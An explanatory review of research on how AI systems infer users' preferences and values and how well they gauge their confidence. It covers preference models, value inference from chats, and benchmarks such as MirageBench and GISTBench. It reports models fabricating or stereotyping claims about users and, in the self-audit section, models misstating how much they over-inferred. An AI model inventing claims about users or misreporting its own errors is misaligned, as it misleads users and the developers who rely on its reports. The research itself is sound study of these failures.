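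Earlier systems of this kind usually estimate a single set of weights, so Maya's weights look equally certain whether she has made three choices or three hundred. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* represents her as a probability distribution instead. Its method, VRF, first places her in a learned space where people with similar preferences are close together. A neural network turns each of her choices into a bell curve over that space. The center estimates her position, and the variance measures the uncertainty of that estimate.

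VRF then multiplies the curves together. The combined center is an average of the original centers, each weighted by 1 divided by its variance. If one choice puts Maya at 1 with a variance of 1, and another puts her at 0 with a variance of 0.25, the second counts four times as much and the combined estimate is 0.2. The new variance is 1/(1 + 4), also 0.2, which is smaller than either original variance, so the estimate becomes more certain as choices accumulate. One user with three choices, all in a consistent style, had a spread of 0.75, while another with ten choices across five styles had a spread of 0.56.

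A drawback of the multiplication is that the combined variance depends only on the separate variances, not on whether the choices agree. Two choices that put Maya at 1 and −1 produce a curve just as narrow as two that both put her at 1. If she likes warm replies on some days and brief ones on others, the system could become confident that she belongs somewhere in between.

A later step partly makes up for this. Each style has its own bell curve in the same space, and Maya's weight on a style increases the closer her curve is to it. Suppose her weight is half on warmth and half on brevity, and one reply leads another by 3 points on warmth but trails by 1 point on brevity. Its average lead is 1 point, which the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula would convert to a 73% chance that she prefers it. VRF also calculates how far the styles disagree. The two leads are each 2 points from their average,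 so their variance is 4, and VRF reduces the lead accordingly:

adjusted lead = average lead / √(1 + π × variance / 8)

The lead falls from 1 to 0.62 and the probability from 73% to 65%. If all of Maya's weight were on one style, the variance would be zero and the adjustment would not change the forecast. The adjustment can make a forecast less confident, but it never changes which reply the system favors.

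The researchers compared VRF with a single Bradley-Terry model shared by all users. On PersonalLLM, which uses synthetic preferences, accuracy rose from 90.4% to 95.3% in the most diverse setting. On PRISM, whose ratings come from real people, it rose only from 60.1% to 61.8%. Calibration improved in three of four settings:

| Test | ECE, shared model | ECE, VRF | Brier score, shared model | Brier score, VRF |
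|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.073 | 0.046 |
| PRISM | 0.084 | 0.027 | 0.240 | 0.224 |
| TL;DR summaries, 100 training choices per user | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.260 | 0.239 |
| TL;DR summaries, 150 training choices per user | 0.116 | 0.122 | 0.250 | 0.245 |

On PRISM, VRF's probabilities are close to the true frequencies, but its Brier score of 0.224 is only a little better than the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast. The shared model ignores differences between users, so comparing VRF with it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from representing users as distributions and how much came simply from personalizing the forecasts.

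VRF's uncertainty is about which kinds of reply Maya prefers. Its styles are positions in a learned space, and they may not correspond to ideas such as warmth or brevity, let alone to values such as tradition or security.

### A posterior over what matters to the user

A system can attach probabilities to the profile itself by keeping many possible versions of it. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends an investment portfolio after a conversation. The system represents an investor by the weights they give to named dimensions, such as risk tolerance or income. It keeps 200 candidate sets of weights and assigns each one a probability, which together approximate a posterior over what the investor cares about.

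A version for careers could hold 200 candidate models of Maya, each with its own weights for family and career. The probability that she puts family before career would be the total probability of the candidates that give family the larger weight. Neither value profiles nor VRF provide this kind of forecast about the claim in her profile.

When the investor chooses between two portfolios, GUIDE updates each candidate's probability with Bayes' rule, using a Bradley-Terry likelihood. When the investor writes a statement such as "I love volatility", a language model first scores how strongly it points up or down on each dimension. GUIDE then uses these scores to raise or lower each candidate's probability by a limited amount, so statements and choices update the same posterior. If the investor mentions a concern that no dimension covers, GUIDE can propose a new dimension and add it during the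 conversation.

Converting text into a likelihood is the weak point. A true likelihood would be the probability that a person with certain weights would make a given statement. GUIDE instead uses a language model's interpretation of the statement, so Tiwari and colleagues call the result a "quasi-likelihood". If Maya writes "I suppose I should stay near my parents", a model might miss her reluctance and treat this as strong evidence that she values family, which would make the posterior too confident.

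The researchers tested GUIDE on five simulated investors, each a language model with hidden weights. They measured regret, which is how much worse the recommended portfolio is for the investor than the best of the 75 available. After one turn, GUIDE's average regret was 0.278, compared with 0.678 and 0.651 for two earlier systems. It had fallen to 0.038 by the fifth turn but rose to 0.081 by the fifteenth. A version that calibrated its weights only with choices between pairs of portfolios ended at 0.027.

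Tiwari and colleagues think that GUIDE's mixture of question types disturbed a posterior that already fitted well. Exact updates with correct likelihoods shouldn't make decisions worse on average, so the rise in regret may also mean that some of GUIDE's updates were too rough. Regret doesn't measure calibration, because a system can recommend the right portfolio while being far too sure of the reasons.

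GUIDE also reports a "confidence" in its recommendation, but this is the gap in expected value between the best portfolio and the runner-up. If the top two portfolios are nearly identical, the gap is small however accurately the system has inferred the investor's preferences.

### Uncertainty about predicted ratings

Recommender systems have much more data about each user than an assistant that has heard two facts about Maya. Researchers have proposed many ways to estimate how far off a predicted rating might be. Coscrato and Bridge (2023) sort these methods into five families in *Estimating and Evaluating the Uncertainty of Rating Predictions and Top-n Recommendations*.

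| Family | What makes the system uncertain about Maya's rating of a film |
|---|---|
| Information | Few people have rated the film, or their ratings vary widely |
| Stability | The prediction changes when developers retrain the system from another starting point or on another sample of the data |
| Error | A second model, trained on the system's past mistakes, expects a large error |
| Distribution | The system predicts a bell curve of ratings for her, and the curve is wide |
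| Multinomial | The system gives each star rating its own probability, and no rating stands out |

A count of a film's ratings is the simplest of these estimates, but it is the same for every user, so a prediction for Maya would appear no more certain than one for someone who joined yesterday. Retraining gives a separate estimate for each pair of user and film, but it requires building several models.

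Coscrato and Bridge compared nine uncertainty estimates on 25 million ratings from MovieLens and 100 million from Netflix. Nobody can observe the true uncertainty of a prediction, so they first checked for patterns that a sensible estimate should show, such as uncertainty falling as a film collects more ratings and rising when people disagree about it. No estimate convincingly showed all the expected patterns. On both datasets, an estimate that compared models trained from different starting points was higher for films with more ratings. Two estimates in the error family were trained on the same predictor's errors, but one rose as a film collected more ratings and the other fell.

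The expected patterns are only rules of thumb. A new film by a famous director may be a safe recommendation despite having few ratings. But if two estimates contradict each other about which films are uncertain, a developer can't simply choose one and display it as the system's confidence.

Most of these estimates aren't probabilities either, so calibration doesn't apply to them directly, but some can be converted. If the system predicts a bell curve for each film, it can calculate the probability that Maya will give at least 4 stars, which Coscrato and Bridge use as a threshold for a relevant film. A prediction of 4.2 stars with a standard deviation of 0.4 gives a 69% probability. A prediction of 4.5 stars with a standard deviation of 1.25 gives 66%, so the film with the lower predicted rating is more likely to get at least 4 stars.

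Predicted ratings near the ends of the scale cause a further problem. A system can predict an average close to 5 stars only by putting nearly all the probability on 5, which leaves little room for spread. Coscrato and Bridge point out that one of the methods will therefore always report low uncertainty for extreme predictions, even when they are wrong.

All of this assumes that the recorded ratings are accurate. *Uncertainty in Recommender Systems*, a dissertation, distinguishes uncertainty about predictions from "label uncertainty", the chance that the recorded interactions are wrong. If Maya's mother uses Maya's account on Sundays, the system could be very certain about a profile that mixes their tastes and fits neither of them.

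### Errors that average calibration hides

GUIDE starts from what is typical of people like the user. It searches survey data for rules about groups. Tiwari and colleagues give the example that 80% of investors aged 55 and over have a shorter time horizon than the average investor, which GUIDE would record as a rule with a confidence of 0.8. Later evidence can overturn the rule for a particular investor, but until then it is wrong about one in five older investors, who may share a trait that the system could have detected.

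In a hypothetical example, an assistant forecasts an 80% chance that a user puts family before career whenever the user visits their parents every week. The claim is true of exactly 80 of 100 such users, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated. These users can be further divided by whether they are in touch with a recruiter.

| Weekly visitors | Users | Forecast | Claim true for | Share true | Gap |
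|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in touch with a recruiter | 75 | 80% | 69 | 92% | 12 points too low |
| In touch with a recruiter | 25 | 80% | 11 | 44% | 36 points too high |
| All | 100 | 80% | 80 | 80% | 0 |

Maya, who wants help answering a recruiter, is one of the 25. The claim is more likely false than true for people in her position, yet the assistant is 80% confident in it. The overall figure doesn't show this because the assistant is underconfident about the larger group, and the two errors cancel out.

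Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a stricter standard. The developer specifies a collection of groups, which may overlap. For example, Maya could be a weekly visitor, in touch with a recruiter and under 40. Forecasts are multicalibrated if they are approximately calibrated overall and within every group.

To achieve this, an algorithm searches for people in the same group with the same forecast, where that forecast is far from the share observed among them. It moves their forecast toward the observed share, then searches again until no large gaps remain. In the example, it would end up with 92% for the 75 users and 44% for the 25. The Brier score would fall from 0.160 to 0.117, because the new forecasts also contain more information. Each correction reduces the average squared error on the data used, so the search eventually stops.

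The standard protects only the groups on the list. If the developer didn't think of recruiters, or the system has no record of who is in touch with one, Maya's group goes unchecked. Shares measured in small groups are also unreliable. With 25 people, a measured share of 44% has a standard error of about 10 points, so correcting the forecast for ever narrower groups soon fits it to noise.

The calibration results for value profiles and VRF pool many people's ratings, so they could hide gaps like these. Sorensen and colleagues propose a check that doesn't require naming groups in advance. For each rater, a researcher could try every available profile and record the lowest loss. If even that loss is high, the profiles may all describe the rater poorly, or the rater may have answered carelessly.

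Multicalibration corrects forecasts for groups, not individuals. The corrected 44% applies equally to the 11 recruiter contacts who put family first and the 14 who don't. To find out which group Maya resembles, the assistant needs evidence about her own reasons.

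## How well values can be inferred from ordinary conversation

Group statistics don't show Maya's own reasons, but ordinary conversation could provide evidence of them, because people tell chat assistants about their jobs, meals and families. Yun and colleagues tested how closely the values a model infers from such conversation match the values people report.

Twenty people chatted with Day, a bot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4. It was instructed to behave like a curious friend, and the instructions did not mention values. Each person had to complete at least eight sessions of five minutes or more, and the average participant sent 159 messages over 24 days. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then read each person's conversations and answered a 57-item values questionnaire as if it were that person, scoring every item from 1 to 6. The participants also completed the questionnaire.

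### Agreement with people's own answers

The model's score matched the participant's exactly on 30.1% of items and came within one point on 63.6%. Random scores would match exactly 17% of the time and come within one point 33% to 50% of the time, depending on the person's answers. The rank correlation between inferred and reported values was about 0.58, where 1 means an identical ordering and 0 means no relationship.

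Beating random scores is not hard, though, and Yun and colleagues don't report how well simply predicting typical answers for everyone would have done. They give a weighted kappa for each value, which corrects for chance agreement and penalizes large misses more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
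|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Caring for close others | 47.6% | 76.2% | 0.33 |
| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Wealth | 22.2% | 49.2% | 0.11 |
| National security | 20.6% | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Independent thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |

On independent thought, the model came within one point of participants' answers in three out of four cases, yet its kappa was almost zero, probably because nearly everyone gave similar answers, which left few differences for the model to detect. The participants' own answers to the three items on this value were also barely consistent with one another, so even a very good model would have had trouble predicting them.

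The two values in the claim about Maya, achievement and caring for close others, were among the better inferred. But "family before career" depends on their order, which small errors can reverse. If Maya would rate caring at 5 and achievement at 4, and the model scores caring at 4 and achievement at 5, each score is off by only one point but the order is wrong.

The model tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition and power. An assistant with the same bias might take Maya's Sunday visits as something she freely enjoys and miss the family custom behind them.

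### Silence read as indifference

One participant, a PhD student, rated the importance of his country being secure and stable a 5. The model rated it a 2, with an explanation written in his voice that this was "not really something I think about". The subject had never come up in his chats with Day.

A user's silence about a value is weak evidence against it unless someone who held the value would probably have mentioned it. Suppose that half of all students care about national security, and that 5% of those who care would bring it up in a month of casual chat, compared with 1% of the rest. By Bayes' rule, a month of silence lowers the probability that a student cares from 50% to only 49%. If the conversation had turned to defense spending, and 60% of those who care would have expressed concern compared with 10% of the rest, silence would lower it to 31%. The model gave a 2 as though the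 subject had come up, when it hadn't.

A system can leave a value blank when a conversation contains no evidence about it. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) describes a system that rates the values people express in their message histories and lets its model answer "No data" in such cases. In pilot tests without that option, models gave artificially low ratings to values that nobody had discussed.

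A model can sometimes infer a value from conversation about related subjects. Another participant in Yun and colleagues' study also gave national security a 5, and the model matched it by combining his interest in strategy games, his reading about AI risk and his plans for law school. But indirect evidence can be very weak. One man rated his interest in being wealthy at 5, while the model rated it at 2, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab, and he called this reasoning "super forced".

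### How participants judged the result

The model had no evidence about the PhD student's view, but its fluent explanation for its 2 made him start to doubt the 5 he had already given. "Wait, this one is really true," he said. "I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues describe this as automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output.

His second thought may have been the better one. Other participants discovered that they had misread an item, and one woman who had rated caring for nature a 5 thought the model's rating of 2 was fair because she did little about it. But once someone has read a persuasive explanation, their agreement is no longer independent evidence that the inference was right.

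Each participant also saw two unlabeled charts of their values, one based on their own questionnaire answers and one on the model's, and chose the one that represented them better. Fifteen of the 20, or 75%, chose their own. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be from 53% to 89%. Of the five who preferred the model's chart, one had misread some questions, and another thought that Koreans like her tend to pick answers in the middle of the scale. Some who chose their own chart said that Day had seen only a small part of their lives.

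In another blind test, participants rated answers that a model had written on their behalf, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). On questions the participants had written themselves, answers based on their chats averaged 4.83, and answers based only on their questionnaire scores averaged 4.62. Answers based on random values still averaged 3.70, while those written to express the opposite of the person's values averaged 2.27. The ratings could reflect an answer's tone as well as its values.

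The participants were in their twenties, and the researchers recruited them through personal and professional networks. Many were changing countries, degrees or careers, which may affect what they value and what they talk about. The agreement figures may not apply to older people or those with more traditional values, for whom the model might work less well.

### Recognizing a value in a text

To infer what Maya values from her messages, a model first has to recognize which values they express. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested this step separately. Models read 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values, and ranked the three best-fitting values for each text. Across 20 models, the first choice was right 68.3% of the time, and the right value was among the three 89.2% of the time. The best model, Gemma 4 26B, was right on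 its first choice 85.9% of the time.

The task is difficult for people too. Two human annotators independently labeled each text and chose the same value only 62.4% of the time. The reference labels came from two other models, and at least one annotator agreed with the label in 95% of cases. Because the set includes only texts on which those two models agreed, its examples are probably clearer than everyday chat.

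Several of the models' errors went mostly in one direction:

| Value in the text | Value the models chose instead | Share of texts with that value | Share for the reverse error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

Universalism is concern for all people and nature, so the first error is to interpret a demand for equal treatment as kindness toward particular people. The last is to interpret an inherited custom as obedience. For example, if Maya wrote that her family has always had lunch together on Sundays, a model might infer that she goes because she is expected to.

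Such errors don't cancel out when a system combines them into a profile. Chetvergov and colleagues found that the models' combined labels overstated openness to change, the group that includes self-direction, by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation, which includes tradition, by 3 points. Yun and colleagues found errors in the same directions for self-direction and tradition. Gaps in the conversation can't explain the bias in the Russian texts, since each was chosen to express a particular value. Part of the bias in the chat study may therefore come from how models interpret text, and a longer conversation would not necessarily remove it. The two studies only partly agree, because the Russian test found almost no bias for the group that includes power.

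Which values readers see in a text also depends partly on their own values. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had 1,079 Americans each label the values in 30 posts from X, covering 5,211 posts in total. Everyone who rated the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" saw concern for equality and no one saw tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly raters held the value helped predict whether they would see it in a post.

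| Comparison with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Another person | 0.201 |
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts where raters agreed | 0.294 |
| The same trained model, adjusted to the rater | 0.334 |

These correlations understate the agreement. Most posts express few values, and if two raters each find one faint but different value in a post, their correlation is slightly negative even though they agree that the other 17 values are absent. The comparisons between rows are more informative. A model trained on shared judgments agreed with individual raters better than other raters did, and adjusting it using 25 questions about how each rater interprets posts improved agreement further. That adjustment helps the model predict what a particular reader will see in a post, but it doesn't show what the post's writer values.

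### Attributing the value to the writer

A message can express a value that its sender doesn't hold. Maya might paste in the recruiter's message, which praises ambition, or ask for help with a colleague's retirement speech about loyalty. A model could label both texts correctly and still put two false claims in her profile. Neither the Russian test nor the study of X posts checks for this mistake, because their labels describe texts rather than the people who wrote them.

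Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, address attribution more directly. Their method, Generative Psychometrics for Values, first has a language model break a person's writing into short statements about how that person sees or treats the world. A second model estimates whether each statement is relevant to a value and, if so, the probabilities that it supports or opposes that value. The score is the difference between them:

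score = probability of support − probability of opposition

A statement with an 80% probability of supporting benevolence and a 10% probability of opposing it scores 0.7. The method then averages the scores for each value across the person's writing. If no statement is relevant to a value, the method leaves that value unmeasured instead of giving it a low score.

In one example, a schoolchild writes in a diary about handing found money to a police officer and about a deskmate who wants to become a pilot. An older method, based on counting words from a dictionary, treats "money" as a sign of power and "goal" as a sign of self-direction, although the goal is the deskmate's. The new method infers benevolence from the child's handing in the money and doesn't attribute the deskmate's goal to the child.

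Like a single set of preference weights, the average doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Two statements by Maya that score 0.9 and 0.5 give her the same 0.7 as a hundred statements that average 0.7.

Ye and colleagues applied the method to 791 blogs and found that 86.6% of the scores for individual statements were consistent with the blogger's overall result. This shows some stability, but a method that misread a blogger the same way every time would also be consistent. The results correlated only weakly with those of an established value dictionary (0.04 to 0.09 for the same four broad values). Average scores for men and women differed in the directions that earlier surveys had found, but this is weak evidence about any individual. The bloggers did not report their own values, so the test can't show whether the method described them correctly.

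### Values that change with the company

Koo and colleagues did compare a model's inferences with people's own reports. Eighteen people supplied 79 chat logs from services such as WhatsApp and Slack, and the system built a separate value profile for each relationship. Before seeing the results, participants recorded how they thought their expressed values differed between relationships. Their reports matched the system's findings better than chance, with an odds ratio of 1.78, where 1 would mean no association. The sample is as small as Yun and colleagues', and the result concerns differences between relationships, not a person's values overall.

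A profile based on one kind of conversation may be misleading because people can express different values to different people. Maya might stress ambition with a colleague and closeness with her mother, and be sincere with both. Her assistant has only her conversations with it to go on, while Schwartz's questionnaire covers her values in general.

Maya's answers to the questionnaire can shift as well. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that brief conversations with each of three commercial language models moved people's reported values toward a more personal focus, mainly by raising the priority of self-enhancement, which includes achievement and power. The effect had faded by the next task. If Maya completed the questionnaire during such a conversation, her answers could appear to confirm a career-minded profile that they would no longer match an hour later.

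### Confidence scores that nobody has checked

In Yun and colleagues' study, Gemini gave a confidence level with each of its questionnaire answers. It was 95% confident that one participant would rate never being shamed a 6, but she rated it a 3. In another case it was 90% confident in a 6 and was exactly right. If confidence around 90% was typical, the model was badly overconfident, since only 30% of its scores were exactly right and 64% were within one point. But two examples aren't enough to establish what was typical, and the researchers don't report whether higher confidence went with better agreement, so the model's calibration remains unmeasured. With 57 answers for each of 20 people, the confidence scores would be enough for a rough reliability diagram.

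*Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (Seki, 2026) comes closer to such a check. Fifteen Japanese users asked ChatGPT to describe them on 18 attributes, to separate what they had said from what it inferred, and to rate its confidence in each inference from 1 to 6. The users then rated how correct each inference was. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.41, so higher confidence tended to go with inferences that users considered more accurate. That figure covers all the attributes, including languages and occupation, so it doesn't show how well the model judged its confidence about values. The confidence scale also isn't tied to probabilities, so a rating of 5 can't be compared with how often such inferences should be correct.

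The model could answer "Not applicable" when it lacked evidence, and it did not infer a place of origin for 7 of the 15 users or a gender for 6. But it inferred "values and worldview" for all 15, including the 5 for whom it listed no relevant stated facts.

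## How often assistants claim more about users than they know

Researchers say a model over-infers when it makes claims about a user that the available evidence does not support, as ChatGPT did for some of Seki's participants. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) used a benchmark called MirageBench to measure how often models over-infer.

### Three facts and six tasks

MirageBench has 150 invented people. Each has a profile of 15 attributes, such as job, diet and living situation, but the model under test sees only three facts, written as remarks the person made. One person is a software engineer in Seattle who went rock climbing last weekend and whose cat knocked over a cup of coffee. The model then does six tasks for each person. It writes a dating profile and a letter of recommendation, plans a weekend in an unfamiliar city, chooses a $100 birthday gift, describes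 the person's home, and says what stresses them most.

A separate judge model, Claude Opus 4.7, picks out every claim a reply makes about the user and assigns it to one of four classes.

| Class | Basis for the claim | Example | What the persona had said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates the evidence | "The user enjoys rock climbing" | Went climbing and found it amazing |
| Reasonable | Goes one common-sense step further | "The user might be a night owl" | Was still watching anime at 4 a.m. |
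| Stereotype | Relies on what people in some group are like | "Your apartment has a modern and functional design" | Works as a software engineer |
| Fabricated | Has no basis in the evidence | "You are looking to meet someone who shares your passion for adventure" | Goes climbing and has a cat |

The over-inference rate is the share of claims in the last two classes. The classes don't correspond to probabilities. A judge might accept "you put family before career" as a reasonable inference from what Maya said, although the evidence in the earlier example made it only 57% likely.

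### How much the models invented

Sun and colleagues tested 12 models and collected 143,616 claims. Over-inference rates ranged from 35.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 48.7% (Qwen3-8B), with an average of 41.6%. Only 24% to 31% of each model's claims were grounded. Fabrications made up 31.1% of all claims and stereotypes 10.5%.

The rate depended more on the task than on the model.

| Task | Grounded | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference rate |
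|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the home | 15.0% | 19.8% | 38.0% | 57.8% |
| Letter of recommendation | 12.0% | 7.8% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Main source of stress | 22.0% | 9.1% | 30.7% | 39.8% |
| Weekend itinerary | 26.0% | 10.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| Dating profile | 34.0% | 4.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Birthday gift | 40.0% | 8.8% | 18.3% | 27.0% |

A model can choose a gift for a climber knowing only that the person climbs. The three facts don't describe the climber's home, so models relied on stereotypes of engineers' apartments. In the letters, they mostly made up achievements, such as mentoring junior colleagues.

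The personas form three groups of 50. Some fit common expectations, like a female nurse who enjoys yoga. Others defy them, like a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting, and the rest are neutral. The over-inference rate was 44.8% for the stereotypical group and 37.0% for the counter-stereotypical one, and all 12 models had a higher rate for the stereotypical group. The models never saw the full profiles, so the gap must come from the three facts. Stereotype claims account for 5.1 points of the 7.8-point gap. The neutral group's rate was 43.9%, almost the same as the stereotypical group's, which suggests that unusual combinations of facts, such as knitting scarves and deadlifting 500 pounds, made the models more careful.

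Models also did better when inference was the whole task. When they were asked only to list what they could infer from the three facts, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the items incorrect. "Incorrect" may not mean quite the same as "unsupported", but the difference in rates is large. The models seem able to draw careful inferences about a user but seem not to apply the same care when they write for one.

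### Asking a model to audit itself

A developer might therefore ask the model to check its own claims before using or storing them. In MirageBench, each model reread its replies, listed the claims it had made about the user and sorted them into the same four classes.

Sun and colleagues first tested whether a model's audits could identify its worst replies. They used the judge's ratings to split each model's replies into those with more over-inference than its median reply and those with less. They then measured AUROC, the probability that the model's audit reports a higher rate for a random reply from the first group than for one from the second. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The models scored from 0.58 (Qwen3-8B) to 0.83 (Qwen3.6-plus), and eight of the 12 reached at least 0.75. That is good enough to help decide which replies to check first. The scores are weaker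 evidence about single claims, because the audits and the judge extracted claims separately. GPT-5.5 listed about 34 claims per reply, while the judge found 12.

A model can rank its replies well and still badly misstate how much over-inference they contain.

| Model | Rate in its own audit | Rate according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% |
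| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 35.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

Across the 12 models, those that reported less over-inference tended to commit more of it. The rank correlation was −0.60, but its 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no real relationship. Much of the correlation comes from two lenient models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini. Without them, it is about −0.33.

The disagreement in level is clearer. Self-reported rates ranged from 13% to 58%, while the judge's ranged only from 35% to 49%, so a model's audit seems to depend heavily on how strictly that model applies the labels. A developer could correct for this by comparing a model's audits with outside judgments. A developer who chose between models by their uncorrected audits could pick one of the worst.

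### Inferences that pile up in memory

Unsupported claims can do more harm once an assistant stores them, because it may treat them as facts in later replies. In a small pilot, the same models kept a written profile of a user over eight rounds of conversation and updated it after each message. GPT-5.5's profile grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round to 125 after the eighth, and Claude Opus 4.6's grew from 15.5 to 104.5. Both removed fewer than 3% of their entries per round. GPT-5.4 nano's profile stayed at about 15 entries because the model replaced most of them each time.

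The pilot covered only two personas, and the models were instructed to keep old entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. Some of the growth was legitimate, since every message contained new information, and nobody judged whether the evidence supported the stored inferences. The contradictions are stronger evidence than the growth, because the instructions allowed models to remove contradicted entries. GPT-5.5 recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" in round two and kept it after round seven, when the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. Sun and colleagues found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because a later message conflicted with it.

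### What the 42% includes

The tasks account for some of the over-inference. The prompts included instructions to be specific and personalized. One task was to write a convincing letter of recommendation, which needs achievements that three casual remarks can't supply. Another was to describe what the model thought the user's home looked like, which requires guessing. The four classes also don't separate hedged claims from confident ones, so the rate doesn't measure overconfidence. For example, the paper classes "your apartment probably has a modern, functional design" as a stereotype, and it would be in the same class without the "probably".

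The judge counts claims as fabricated even when the user's request implies them. When a user asked for a weekend itinerary, it classed "The user is planning a weekend trip" as fabricated because none of the three facts mentioned travel. Most people would consider the request good evidence of a trip. Sun and colleagues accept that the rates for such tasks are upper bounds.

The 42% figure is a rate of over-inference, which the judge defines as making a claim the three facts don't support, so even a correct guess about the engineer's apartment counts. This is a fair standard for a system that can't look up the truth. But testing calibration would also require knowing how many of the unsupported claims were right and how confident the model was in each.

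Using a model as the judge is a smaller problem. One person labeled 400 claims without seeing the judge's answers and agreed with it 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference. When they disagreed, the judge was usually more lenient. If the annotator's corrections held for all the claims, the overall rate would rise from about 42% to about 46%. Other annotators might classify some claims differently, however. The judge also belongs to the same model family as Claude Opus 4.6, which had the second-lowest rate, and the researchers did not repeat the scoring with a judge from another company.

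### Claims drawn from real conversations

Personas with three tidy facts are also unlike real users, whose conversations are longer and messier. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had Llama 3.3 70B list lasting attributes of users from their chat histories, and discarded any that the model gave a confidence below 0.4. Annotators then judged 1,983 attributes of 47 real and 30 synthetic users, accepting each one, rejecting it or marking it as uncertain. They found problems with an additional 22% of the attributes when the conversations were real, so tests on synthetic users may make inferring attributes look easier than it is.

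GPT-5.4 sorted the uncertain cases by cause. In 53.9% of them, the extracting model had generalized too far, for example by recording that a user "is learning French" after one translation request. By that standard, inferring that a user "might be a night owl" from one late night is also doubtful, though MirageBench accepts it. In another 20.3%, nothing in the excerpt that annotators saw supported the claim. In 16.1%, the model had mistaken the content of a task for a fact about the user, for example by recording five years of marketing experience from a fictional cover letter.

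Many of these errors were easy to repair. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the annotators' decisions, then sent the attributes it flagged back to the extracting model for revision. In a trial on 250 attributes, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to above 90%. The classifier caught 92.6% of the problematic attributes in its own test, although about four in ten of its flags were wrong. The annotators agreed with each other only modestly (a kappa of 0.31). They were also judging strangers, so their acceptance shows that an attribute looked well supported but not that the user would recognize it.

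### Checking interests against a viewing history

A recommender's records allow a more mechanical check, because a program can count likes and skips. *GISTBench* (Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, asked models to name a user's interests from a history of short videos and to cite the videos that supported each one. A judge model discards irrelevant citations, and the benchmark applies a fixed rule to the rest. An interest needs two deliberate signs of approval (such as likes or shares), three long watches, or one deliberate sign and two long watches. It fails if the cited videos include more than three skips.

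In the paper's example, a user liked one basketball video, shared another and watched two more at length, so "NBA Basketball Highlights" passed. The user also watched two Italian cooking videos at length and skipped two, but "Italian Cooking Recipes" failed because it needed a third long watch. The model's prompt included these thresholds.

The benchmark groups similar interests into categories and calculates two scores. Precision is the share of a model's categories that pass. Recall compares the categories that passed with all those that any tested model verified for that user. Each synthetic user in the table below combines activity sampled from at least ten real people with similar interests. The last column comes from 593 individual users.

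| Model | Precision, synthetic users | Recall, synthetic users | Precision, real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4% | 43.9% | 57.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.1% | 60.5% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.6% | 34.3% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5 | 67.8% | 53.5% | not tested |
| Claude 4.6 | 50.0% | 49.1% | not tested |

On the synthetic users, every model had higher precision than recall. Fostiropoulos and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is missing real interests, not inventing false ones. But the two scores have the same numerator, so precision is higher whenever a model names fewer categories than the total verified across all models. Adding models to the comparison can lower recall but not raise it. On real users, about four in ten of even the most precise model's categories failed verification.

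An interest that fails the rule may still be real, since nearly all failures involved too little positive evidence and far fewer involved too many skips or dislikes. Scores also depend on the chosen thresholds. Raising each threshold by one step cut GPT-OSS-120B's combined score from 67.8% to 43.1%, though the ranking of models changed little. The 593 real users also reported their own interests in a survey, and the survey's ranking of eight models correlated at 0.67 with the benchmark's. This supports using the rule to compare models, but it doesn't establish how often an interest that passes is real.

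Giving a model more evidence at once helped. When GPT-OSS-120B received 200 interactions per prompt instead of 50, it listed 49 interests instead of 109, and its precision rose from 74.4% to 88.9%. But even a well-supported interest is only a preference, not a value.

### Inferences from identity cues

Both benchmarks check claims that a model writes down. But an inference can also affect a reply that never mentions it, for example, if Maya's assistant left distant jobs off a list.

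Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, looked for unstated inferences about users inside three small open models. Simulated users introduced themselves, with or without giving their age, gender, race or social class, and then asked six questions about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. In some conversations, these items were stereotypical of a particular group. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect from the model's internal activity which group it associated with the user.

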